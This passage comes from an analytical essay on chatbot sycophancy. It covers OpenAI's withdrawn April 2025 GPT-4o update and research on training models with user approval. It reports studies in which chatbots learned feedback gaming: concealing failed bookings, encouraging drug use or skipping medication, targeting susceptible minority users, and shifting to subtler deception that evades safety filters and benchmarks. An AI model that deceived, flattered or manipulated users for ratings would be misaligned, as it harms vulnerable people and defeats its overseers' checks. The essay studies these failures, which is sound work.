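The published accounts differ on how specific the specialists' warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the New York Times that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion was never included in the formal test results. In either case, the specialists who judged the chatbot's manner had doubts about it, and OpenAI overrode them.

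OpenAI's automated tests did not detect the problem because none of those required for a release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered malicious users trying to cause direct harm, rather than ordinary users asking, for example, for an opinion on their café. Yet OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

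The A/B test was poorly suited to filling this gap. It relied partly on thumbs ratings, so a model trained to earn thumbs-up should do well on it. If the reward favoured the wrong answers, the test probably did too. Picking the most popular of several candidate models also resembles best-of-N sampling, except that the choice is between models rather than responses. An agreeable model could therefore have won even if OpenAI had never trained on thumbs ratings.

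An average can also conceal a strong objection from a minority. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of ratings for the old version are thumbs-up. With the new version, the rate rises to 83% in the nine-tenths of ratings that come from people who enjoy the extra warmth, and falls to 60% in the tenth that come from people who find it false. The overall rate is

0.9 × 83% + 0.1 × 60% = 80.7%

On this measure the update is a slight improvement, although some users like it far less than before.

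How many users return each day, like retention at Meta, doesn't show whether a chatbot helped them. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. But OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month, and those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may use it more, so the study doesn't show that heavy use caused those outcomes.

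### How far the thumbs signal was to blame

OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change in the update "may have played a part" in the shift towards agreement, and that user feedback was "likely amplifying" it. The update also included changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations, and to the freshness of its training data. OpenAI indicated that there were other changes.

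Memory could make a chatbot more sycophantic without any change in the reward. Stored complaints about a landlord, for example, give the chatbot more information about what the tenant would like to hear. OpenAI had seen memory worsen the effects of sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Willison also suspected memory but acknowledged that the post did not establish it as the cause. OpenAI did not explain how fresher data might have contributed.

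OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own and that the trouble came from combining them. That is possible, but the individual checks are weak evidence for it. The release process had no sycophancy test, so a single change could have made the model more sycophantic and still looked like an improvement.

OpenAI could have isolated the effect of the thumbs signal by training two versions that differed only in whether they received it, then comparing how often each sided with users who were wrong. Testing every combination of thumbs, memory and fresher data would take eight versions. Neither post reports such an experiment. Restoring the old model doesn't help identify the cause either, because it reversed all the changes at once.

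Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that OpenAI's teams examined what went into HH and found that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. This supports OpenAI's public account but doesn't independently confirm it, because the finding comes from inside the company and the article doesn't describe the evidence that persuaded the teams.

OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries count among the updates that Altman had called too sycophantic. It chose GG because an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. If thumbs ratings first became a reward in April, something else must have made GG too agreeable. But the company's first post suggests that it had been training on them earlier, in which case they may have contributed to the sycophancy of both versions.

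The thumbs signal probably made the April update more sycophantic. OpenAI, which blamed the signal, could inspect the training and had little to gain by faulting its own choice of reward. Meta's live test had also shown that rewarding approval changes a chatbot's tone. But it is unknown how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs signal, and this case can't show that the signal would have had the same effect without the other changes.

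### What the complaints say about influence

Like a persuasion experiment, and unlike ordinary thumbs ratings, OpenAI's A/B test compared groups of users who received different versions of the chatbot. But like the ratings, it didn't measure the chatbot's effect on people's beliefs.

The public reaction is some evidence that chatbot users are harder to influence than participants in the persuasion experiments. Within two or three days, many users had recognised that the chatbot was flattering them and objected, whereas participants in the experiments rarely noticed false claims. The flattery may have been easier to notice because doing so took no specialist knowledge. Anyone can tell that soggy cereal is a poor basis for a café, but a tenant would need to know the research on rent control to notice that a chatbot had cited only the favourable half of it.

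Wide release also let users compare replies. Someone in an A/B test usually sees only their own conversations and may take a compliment as sincere. Once everybody had the update, people could post absurd replies and find that strangers had received the same praise. Repetition may have mattered too, since users could well tire of praise they had given a thumbs-up a few days earlier. In its first post, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

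However, the people who complained were not necessarily the ones the chatbot influenced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the critics as OpenAI's most vocal users. Someone who believed their business idea was brilliant had no reason to object when the chatbot agreed. Flattery that works is therefore much harder to observe than flattery that fails and draws complaints. Nobody recorded users' opinions before and after the update, so the number of beliefs it changed or strengthened is unknown.

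The episode is better evidence about approval than about persuasion. A model could please users on average, alarm specialists, and provoke a public outcry in the same month. This fits the earlier experiments in which people rated sycophantic answers well, and it suggests that the same people can judge a model differently at another time or after discussing it with each other.

### A more persuasive GPT-4o from March 2025

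The last of three British studies by Hackenburg and colleagues directly measured the persuasiveness of GPT-4o from around this time, though not of the withdrawn update. It tested a version dated 27 March 2025 alongside one dated 6 August 2024. Conversations with the March version moved opinion by 11.76 points relative to the control group, compared with 8.62 for the older version. A direct comparison put the difference at 3.50 points.

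This is a large gap for two versions of one model. Hackenburg and colleagues consider the versions equal in scale and attribute the difference to post-training, the later stage of training, when developers use rewards and example answers to shape a model's behaviour. They estimate that training a model with a hundred times as much computing power as today's leading models would add only 3.19 points. The March version also persuaded people more than GPT-4.5 (10.51 points) and xAI's Grok-3 (9.05), both probably much larger.

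In the researchers' checks, its share of accurate claims was also about 12.5 percentage points lower than the August version's. When told to argue with facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With the other strategies, it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate.

The evidence doesn't support connecting these figures with thumbs ratings. The March version predates the withdrawn update by four weeks. Its date is close to GG's, but Hackenburg and colleagues don't identify the two as the same model. They also couldn't see what OpenAI had changed in post-training, so the cause of the gain is unknown. A tendency to agree with users would not obviously have made the March version more persuasive, since the researchers had assigned it a side to defend. The greater number of claims is a likelier explanation, because the number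 of claims correlated closely with persuasion across the experiments.

The result shows that a developer's ordinary updates can make a model substantially more persuasive even when, as far as outsiders know, the developer was not training it to persuade. A/B tests that count approval and visits would not reveal such a change.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to treat behavioural faults, including deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality, as possible reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to expert testers' opinions, and let some volunteers try models early. In its first post, it said it would change how it used feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, though it did not promise to stop training on thumbs ratings. The new weighting could discourage only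 flattery that users tire of.

The restored version remained a concern. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases don't establish that the chatbot caused the crises. The withdrawn update was in general use for less than a week, so it can't account for most of a problem that lasted through the spring and summer.

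GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, describes a new reward that works directly against sycophancy, one known weakness of training on user approval. OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real use, and trained the model to keep the score low.

On a fixed set of test messages, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, GPT-5's standard model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, GPT-5's standard model gave sycophantic answers less often than the latest GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI did not give the underlying rates, so it is unclear how common sycophantic answers remained. The comparison was with GPT-4o as it stood that summer, not the version withdrawn in April.

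Training on a measured sycophancy score risks the same kind of reward hacking as training on thumbs ratings. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, argues that targeting sycophancy could teach a model to flatter people in ways they don't notice. It says subtler flattery is a large improvement in the short term, but predicts that the approach will fail in the long run. The fall in sycophancy in real use doesn't answer this objection, because OpenAI can count only the sycophancy that its measure detects.

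Two independent studies are consistent with the company's figures. Both are mentioned in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which relays an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report. Researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, found that the later GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. By the time of the report, people had filed at least 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over harm they attributed to GPT-4o.

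OpenAI's later tests have focused on vulnerable users. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. From then on, its standard pre-release tests covered emotional reliance (unhealthy attachment to the chatbot) and signs of delusion, psychosis or mania.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports broadly similar results to the previous version in simulated conversations where an artificial user puts pressure on the model over many turns. OpenAI also reviewed safety during its tests with real users and saw no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. That review addresses part of what went wrong in April 2025, when the live test had no adequate measure of the chatbot's behaviour. The card includes tests of safety, health advice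 and factual accuracy, but no separate score for sycophancy.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. In programming tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. A chatbot could pass all of these tests and still tell the tenant that every serious economist supports rent caps. Measuring that requires a test in which the user holds a mistaken or one-sided opinion and wants the chatbot to agree.

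### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

Public pressure helped to remove the April update, and it later helped to bring GPT-4o back. OpenAI withdrew the model altogether when it released GPT-5, then restored it for paying subscribers after strong protests, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) recounts. Users told OpenAI that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style, and some felt that with GPT-5 they had lost a friend.

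OpenAI had commercial reasons to listen to users. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The company also let users choose among personalities such as "candid" and "friendly", so one default no longer has to please everyone. But if friendliness and agreement go together, users can still choose the personality that agrees with them most.

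OpenAI (2026) retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. If that percentage covers all users, it understates the model's appeal, because free users could not select it. OpenAI said that feedback from GPT-4o's supporters had directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API.

User preferences thus continued to influence ChatGPT, but it is unclear whether thumbs ratings still serve as a reward. The closest public statement concerns GPT-5's router, the component that decides which model answers a message. OpenAI trains it continuously on signals that include how often users prefer an answer, when they switch models, and whether answers are correct. A router rewarded for preference could learn to send a message to whichever model users like better, even if neither model trains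 on thumbs ratings. OpenAI doesn't mention thumbs ratings in the training-data sections of the system cards for GPT-5, GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-6 Astra.

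## What models learn when trained to please users

OpenAI's April 2025 update changed several things at once, so it can't show what a reward for user approval does by itself. Williams and colleagues had studied this in a simulation published in November 2024. They took a chatbot that behaved well in nearly all of their tests, trained it repeatedly on simulated thumbs ratings, and found that it learned harmful or deceptive ways of getting positive ratings.

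They call this *feedback gaming*, a form of reward hacking in which a model wins approval by influencing or deceiving the person giving feedback. They distinguish it from feedback tampering, which changes the person more deeply, for instance by altering their lasting preferences. A chatbot that falsely reports a successful booking is gaming the feedback, because the user still wants a real ticket.

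### How the simulation worked

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 opening situations for it. Training then repeated four steps:

1. The chatbot replied to a fresh batch of simulated users.
2. A language model put itself in each user's place and rated the reply from 1 to 10.
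3. The researchers labelled the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. They trained the chatbot on these labels with KTO, the method for separate good and bad labels, and started again with the updated version.

The researchers derived the thumbs from ratings because the simulated users were very bad at giving feedback only occasionally, as real users do. One conversation in eight contributed a label, and the label always reflected how satisfied the simulated user was. This signal is cleaner than a developer could expect from a live product, where users press a button far less often and sometimes for reasons unrelated to the answer.

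### What the chatbot learned

In the therapy setting, users described a temptation such as gambling, theft or drug use, and the simulated rater favoured replies that supported acting on it. For overspending, the rater was told that the user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". After training, the chatbot stopped mentioning the consequences and encouraged the behaviour. It told a chef recovering from heroin addiction that taking a small dose before a critic's visit was a great idea.

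In the booking setting, users asked for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, and the booking tool always failed. Users wouldn't know about the failure unless the chatbot told them, and its instructions stated this. Because users rated error messages badly, the chatbot learned to conceal the error. It claimed that the booking had succeeded, questioned whether the trip was a good idea, or kept asking for details.

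The advice setting most resembles a persuasion experiment, because what the user did next affected the reward. The simulated users were undecided about something risky, such as skipping prescribed medication. After the chatbot replied, another model estimated how likely the user was to go ahead, and the simulation used that probability to decide at random whether they did. Users who went ahead reported a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the dangers and greatly increased the share of users who took the risk. It told a transplant patient that missing one dose of an anti-rejection drug probably wouldn't matter. Williams and colleagues concede that this setup is unrealistic. Influencing users raised the reward because the simulation made the harmful choice pleasant, and real users would often regret it.

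#### Political questions

The political setting had four groups of users (liberal, conservative, socialist and alt-right), with 3,200 opening messages for each. In one message, the user worries that screens in classrooms are displacing handwriting and mental arithmetic, and asks whether the chatbot thinks schools should return to basics. The chatbot was told only to be a helpful assistant, so it had to infer the user's ideology from the question. The simulated rater was given the user's ideology and told that the user would prefer replies that matched it. Each conversation ended after the chatbot's first reply.

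Agreement was already high before training and rose further, until the chatbot endorsed even the most extreme views. In one example from Williams and colleagues, a user asked whether violence is sometimes necessary for political change, and the trained chatbot replied that it was "absolutely necessary" and praised Stalin for crushing dissent.

The researchers had told the rater to reward agreement, so the chatbot predictably became more agreeable. Two other findings are more informative. A few rounds of training overcame the original model's safety training, and the chatbot could infer enough about a user's politics from one question to take their side. The same process could teach it to tell the tenant from earlier sections that rent caps work and a landlord that they fail.

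This setting shows how a reward for approval can train a chatbot to agree with users. The experiments with human participants suggest that such agreement may strengthen a real user's belief. This setting doesn't show that the chatbot changed anyone's opinion, because the simulated users had fixed preferences and the researchers did not measure their attitudes before and after the reply.

### How a chatbot can target a minority

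Some users in the therapy setting would probably not welcome encouragement to gamble or take drugs, so Williams and colleagues created a second group of users who gave good ratings to replies that discouraged the harmful behaviour. They then reduced the share of susceptible users to as little as 2%. The chatbot still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while treating nearly everyone else appropriately.

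An example with invented ratings shows why a model can get a higher reward by giving encouraging replies only to susceptible users. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are susceptible. They rate an encouraging reply 9 out of 10 and a careful one 3, while the other 980 rate the encouraging reply 2 and the careful one 8.

| Chatbot's behaviour | Rating from 980 other users | Rating from 20 susceptible users | Average |
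|---|---|---|---|
| Careful with everyone | 8 | 3 | 7.90 |
| Encouraging with everyone | 2 | 9 | 2.14 |
| Encouraging only with susceptible users | 8 | 9 | 8.02 |

Telling the groups apart adds 0.12 to the average rating, which is the share of susceptible users multiplied by the difference in their ratings (0.02 × 6). The gain stays positive however small the susceptible group is. A developer who watched only the average might not notice such a small change.

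The calculation assumes that the chatbot can identify susceptible users without mistakes. With these ratings, an encouraging reply gains 6 points if the user is susceptible and loses 6 if not, so it raises the expected rating only when the user is more than 50% likely to be susceptible. If 1 user in 50 is susceptible, a clue must be more than 49 times as common among susceptible users as among others to raise that likelihood above 50%.

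In the main experiment the clues were this plain. Each user came with a short profile, presented as the chatbot's notes from earlier conversations, and the profiles of susceptible users described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. To check whether the result relied on such obvious descriptions, Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with other clues, this time with equal numbers of susceptible and other users:

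- When profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, the chatbot learned to encourage the users who liked red, and it learned this faster than it had with the word "gullible".
- When there was no profile and the opening message gave little away, the chatbot struggled to distinguish the groups after one message but had no trouble after two.
- When the opening messages were identical, so that only later messages could reveal the difference, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

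The colour test shows that a clue can be unrelated to vulnerability, as long as it correlates with the ratings. A developer therefore couldn't prevent targeting just by removing words such as "gullible" from a chatbot's memory. The other two tests support the idea that several turns of conversation make user feedback riskier by giving the model more information about the person judging it.

However, the results with equal groups don't carry over directly to a small minority, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a clue appears in 75% of susceptible users' conversations and 20% of other users'. If 2% of all users are susceptible, only about 7% of the people who show that clue will be:

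(0.02 × 0.75) / (0.02 × 0.75 + 0.98 × 0.20) = 0.07

With the invented ratings, the careful reply would then receive a higher reward. So whether a chatbot learns to target a rare group depends heavily on how clearly that group's members reveal themselves.

### Why annotators are harder to target

A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer. It can learn tricks that work on annotators in general, such as sounding confident, but it can't give one answer to a trusting annotator and another to a sceptical one. In the example, this leaves only the strategies in the first two rows of the table, and being careful with everyone gets a much higher reward than encouraging everyone.

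Williams and colleagues mention one exception, annotators who chat with the model themselves, as Anthropic's crowd-workers did in 2022. These annotators also reveal something about themselves as they write. Whether the model talks to the person rating it therefore matters more than whether that person is paid. To get the protection that annotators offer, a developer would need to have them rate conversations they took no part in.

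### How the chatbot justified its advice

The researchers also asked a chatbot trained with 10% susceptible users to write out its reasoning before replying, a step they hadn't used in training. The reasoning nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. In the most extreme test, according to the user's profile, thousands of doctors were certain he would die if he took methamphetamine. The chatbot advised against the drug in only one of 20 attempts.

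Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after people's tendency to find arguments for conclusions they already favour. They caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer. They also used an unusually forceful prompt, which told the chatbot to keep questioning its motives. The result still suggests that asking a chatbot to think before it replies wouldn't correct a habit it learned from a reward.

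### Attempts to prevent it

A developer would probably not train on user feedback alone. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed in examples from two public safety datasets, whose labels favour harmless answers. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell only slightly. The examples covered harmful requests in general, while the simulated feedback still rewarded harmful replies to particular users.

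The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, inspect conversations before training and reject the harmful ones. They tried giving it a short general instruction, a long list of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a low cutoff. In another version, they used rejected replies as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked best everywhere.

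In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned another form of deception. It steered users away from booking at all, for example by raising doubts about New York's weather. This is probably harder to catch, since a traveller soon discovers that there is no ticket but may never learn why the chatbot discouraged the booking. The filter let many such conversations through, even though the researchers had shown it the failed booking and told it that hiding errors was deceptive.

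Filters failed for a different reason in the therapy and political settings. They removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. Williams and colleagues expected rejections in only one of the four political groups, because agreement with the other three wasn't especially objectionable. A filter designed to detect harm would probably not reject a friendly, one-sided answer about rent control.

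### Why standard tests missed the change

After training, the researchers gave their chatbots two tests of sycophancy that Sharma and others had published in 2023. One has 1,070 quiz questions, to which the user sometimes adds a right or wrong guess. In the other, the chatbot comments on 210 poems, arguments and mathematical solutions, and the user may say beforehand that they like or dislike the work. Training on user feedback often did not change the scores. The chatbot trained in the therapy setting with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original model.

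The chatbots' habits spread to new topics and sometimes to new settings. For example, a chatbot trained only in the advice setting also lied about bookings. The tests probably missed the problem because quiz questions contain none of the clues that set off the harmful behaviour. Adding safety data made matters worse in one respect, because it improved the test scores without removing the behaviour in the therapy setting.

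A quiz that puts the user's opinion and question in one message may also underestimate how far a chatbot yields once the user argues back. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites work by Kim and Khashabi, who found that models give way more readily to an objection in a follow-up message than to the same objection presented alongside the original answer for evaluation. They also found that casual objections swayed models more than formal critiques did.

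Williams and colleagues found that another language model could spot the harmful replies in the therapy and political settings when it read conversations like those used in training. Outside evaluators would struggle to do the same because only the developer has such conversations. OpenAI's sycophancy test for GPT-5 is closer to this approach than a quiz is, because it uses conversations that resemble real use. But to detect targeting, OpenAI would need to include susceptible users in the test and report their results separately.

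### How much a simulation can show

An obvious objection to the study by Williams and colleagues is that the feedback came from simulated users. They reply that a live experiment would be costly and could be unethical, since it would mean repeatedly releasing a chatbot that might encourage drug use. They aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge, and didn't try to estimate how common it would be. They also argue that their case holds even if only a small minority of users reward harmful replies.

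Such a minority plausibly exists. Claude users gave more thumbs-up than average to conversations that could distort their beliefs or decisions, though few of those conversations were as extreme as the simulated ones. It is less certain that real users reveal their susceptibility as clearly as a profile describing a user as gullible. If they don't, a chatbot would have much more difficulty identifying a group that makes up 2% of users.

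Conversations in the simulation lasted one or two exchanges. The researchers tried up to 10, but training became unstable and did not produce significantly more harm. They attribute this to their training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long conversations improve, though their own longer runs don't support that prediction yet.

The researchers repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, to address doubts about the size of the original model. Problematic behaviour rose significantly in these models too, even though the researchers had spent less effort adjusting the training. But 27 billion parameters is still small by commercial standards, and developers of leading chatbots put far more work into safety training. These tests can't show how well that safety training would hold up if models were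 rewarded for user approval.

Events outside the laboratory offer some support. Williams and colleagues point out that, as of 2024, the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from some of the few companies publicly known to train on forms of user feedback. The behaviour OpenAI later reported in its April 2025 update resembles a milder form of what was seen in the therapy setting. No one isolated the effect of the feedback in any of these cases.

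### Training on real people's ratings

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence from real people. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a close relative of the model in the simulation, on the scores that PRISM's 1,500 participants from 75 countries had given to chatbot replies in 2023. One version learned from everyone's pooled scores. A personalised version also learned a short numerical code for each participant, which it received along with that participant's messages.

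Two years after the original study, 530 of its participants returned. Without knowing which was which, they chatted with both trained versions, the original model, and a model that had only a written description of them. They discussed a subject of their choice, their values, a controversial issue and their emotional wellbeing.

People preferred the models trained on ratings. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the personalised version 5.8 points above the original and the pooled version 4.3 points above it. Another language model graded the chatbots' replies for four traits on scales from 1 to 10. The table shows how much training changed each trait and how many rating points a one-point increase in that trait was associated with, holding the other traits and reply length constant.

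| Trait | Change after training | Rating points per point of trait |
|---|---|---|
| Specific, tailored content | +0.46 | 4.88 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 |
| Relationship-seeking (acting like a friend) | +0.63 | 1.11 |
| Willingness to take a clear position | −0.11 | No detectable effect |

Multiplying the two columns gives a rough estimate, based on correlations, of what each trait contributed to the ratings. The rise in sycophancy corresponds to about 1.1 points, and the rise in specific content to about 2.2. The trained models also wrote longer replies, which people tended to prefer. Flattery therefore accounted for only part of the models' appeal, and training on ratings also brought some real improvement.

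The rise in sycophancy is much milder than the changes in the simulation. One likely reason is that training used fixed ratings, which participants had given to replies from 21 other models in 2023. No one rated the new chatbot's own replies during training, so the process couldn't reward a slightly more flattering reply and then build on it. Williams and colleagues repeated that cycle many times, as Cursor now does with its coding models. PRISM's participants also had nothing like a failed booking or an addiction to hide from the chatbot.

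The participants were also paid and knew they were evaluating models, unlike chatbot users who press thumbs-up while doing something else. The experiment didn't measure whether the more sycophantic models changed anyone's opinions.

The study doesn't settle whether the chatbot targeted particular users either. The personalised version could treat individuals differently, yet its ratings were only 1.5 points higher than the pooled version's. A difference that small doesn't rule out targeting, because targeting a small minority would raise the average very little, as the earlier arithmetic shows. Kirk and colleagues report the increase in sycophancy for the two trained versions combined, so the results don't show whether personalisation made the chatbot more sycophantic towards some people than others.

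#### Real and simulated users compared

Kirk and colleagues repeated their study with GPT-4o playing each participant, which helps show how far such simulations can be trusted. The simulated participants put the four models in the same order of popularity as the real participants did, and sycophancy raised their preferences by a similar amount. They were much worse at predicting individual preferences. When they held their own conversations, they chose the same favourite as the real participant 32% of the time, while random guessing would match 25% of the time. Real participants' ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

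These results support the part of the simulation about users' general taste for agreement more than the part about singling out individuals. The simulated participants also volunteered more about their beliefs and experiences than real people did (3.9 against 2.5 on a 10-point scale). If the simulated users in Williams and colleagues' experiment were equally forthcoming, the chatbot had an easier task than it would have had with real users.

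Simulations could also miss a gradual escalation of sycophancy that occurs with real users. In conversations with real people, when either side sent a more sycophantic message, the other's next message was slightly more sycophantic, after allowing for each side's earlier behaviour. With simulated users, the models became less sycophantic after an agreeable message. El and Zou (2025) are more optimistic in *Moloch's Bargain*, citing a growing body of work that finds promise in training with simulated users. The comparison by Kirk and colleagues used a fairly basic simulation, and better ones may behave more like people.

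### Training for warmth

Meta's training on heart reactions made its chatbot warmer, but it is unclear whether the chatbot also became more sycophantic. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested the effects of warmth itself by training models directly for warmth, without user ratings. Their study is therefore relevant to what may happen after training on user approval has made a chatbot friendlier.

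Researchers took real conversations with chatbots, rewrote each reply in a warmer style while trying to preserve its content, and trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies. The models ranged from one with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o. The researchers then asked the original and warm versions factual and medical questions and tested whether the models would promote conspiracy theories.

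The warm versions gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The originals' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as suggesting London when asking for the capital of France, and was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the example of a question about whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warm one described coughing as "an interesting response".

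Further tests make it likely that warmth was responsible. Three models trained on the same conversations in a cold, direct style made about as many errors as the original models, or fewer. The warm models also did about as well as the original models on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model scored lower on one test. The training hadn't made them generally less capable, and a developer who ran only those tests would have seen little wrong. Instructing a model to be warm, instead of training it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

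However, the link between tone and agreement may come partly from the training data. Ibrahim and colleagues include "validating language" in their definition of warmth, along with empathy and informality. A model that learns to validate feelings might easily start validating claims too, whereas one that learned only to be cheerful might not. In PsyPost's *Training AI chatbots to be warm and empathetic makes them less factually accurate*, Ibrahim says she doesn't think the lesson is that warmth is bad.

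Her results are still relevant to user feedback because they show an indirect route to sycophancy. Even if users never rewarded a false answer and only preferred a friendly tone, training on their approval could make the chatbot agree with false beliefs more often, because friendly writing and agreement occur together in the text it learned from.

### Sycophancy before feedback training

Models may also tend to agree with users before any training on human judgements, because they first learn from text in which people often agree with one another. Perez and colleagues found sycophancy in models at this stage, but *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* notes that a later attempt to reproduce the finding with OpenAI's models failed. If the original finding is right, user feedback can't be the only source of sycophancy.

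Feedback could still make it much worse. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the usual form of training, in which a penalty holds the model close to its starting point. Take a simplified case in which the model can either endorse a user's false belief or correct it. The ideal result of such training is then

new odds of endorsing = old odds × exp(*d* / β)

Here *d* is how much more reward endorsement receives than correction, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model endorses the tenant's mistaken claim 10% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 9. If *d* equals β, the odds rise by a factor of 2.7 and the model endorses the claim 23% of the time. If *d* is twice β, it endorses the claim 45% of the time. If correction receives more reward, *d* is negative and the same training makes endorsement rarer. The reward for agreement therefore multiplies the model's existing odds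 of agreeing, so a developer can reduce sycophancy by changing the reward even if the model tended to agree before this training.

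## User signals that may be harder to win by influence

A developer could try to make a chatbot less sycophantic by relying on annotators instead of rewarding user approval, but would then lose what users know about their own requests. A tenant, for example, knows what a letter to the landlord is meant to achieve.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same case against relying on annotators as the Meta team that trained a chatbot on hearts, and adds that users' requests are more varied than annotators'. On a measure of how much requests differ from one another, WildChat scored 0.865 and Anthropic's crowd-worker data 0.751, although a newer annotated dataset came close at 0.848. A model trained on conversations from 1,268 users also did better than one trained on a similar amount of data from 10.

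Users' messages can also suggest different preferences from the buttons they press. When Jin and colleagues used a language model to infer the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their conversations, 84.5% seemed to want serious, formal answers and 4.9% casual or humorous ones. Training on heart reactions, by contrast, led Meta's chatbot to use more exclamation marks. The products and their users differ, but what a developer concludes about users' preferences probably depends a good deal on which signal it collects.

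Users may also reveal faults that other judges miss. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took 1,000 answers that users had complained about and had a language model revise each one twice, once with the complaint and once without. Another model checked whether each revision dealt with the complaint. Google's Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 70% of the time without the complaint and 89% with it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B succeeded 26% of the time without it and 53% with it.

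This comparison favours the complaint, because a revision written to satisfy a complaint will tend to satisfy it whether or not the user was right. The checking model also agreed only weakly with a human reader on these conversations (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24). In a cleaner test, the researchers had a model insert four types of error into good answers to 500 requests, for instance by cutting a condition from a database command so that it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. Simulated complaints raised the larger model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6% and the smaller one's from 42.7% to 77.9%. The checking model agreed well with the human reader in this test (a kappa of 0.81).

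Judges who don't see the user's complaint can easily overlook the improvement. A stronger AI judge compared revisions from real conversations where only the revision written with the complaint had fixed the fault. It preferred that revision in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't test human annotators this way, but annotators usually don't see a later complaint either.

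A thumbs-up reflects both what users know and how the chatbot made them feel. Developers could try to separate the two by asking users for judgements later, reading their corrections, checking what happened after the conversation, or using ratings only to find faults.

### Judgements made after the consequences

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot learns to be more honest if users rate it after seeing how its advice turned out. They simulated the outcomes because letting real people suffer from bad advice would be slow and ethically doubtful.

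In the main test, the chatbot worked in a shop and could see a table of three products with eight features each. The customer, played by a language model, couldn't see the table and had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. It asked questions, bought one product or none, and then compared the service with the service in another conversation. In ordinary training, the customer based this judgment only on the conversation. In hindsight training, it also learned whether the purchase met the requirement before judging.

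Liang and colleagues separately scored how well the customer did. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. For a suitable purchase, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A customer who paid $1,500 when the cheapest suitable television cost $1,000 would score 0.67.

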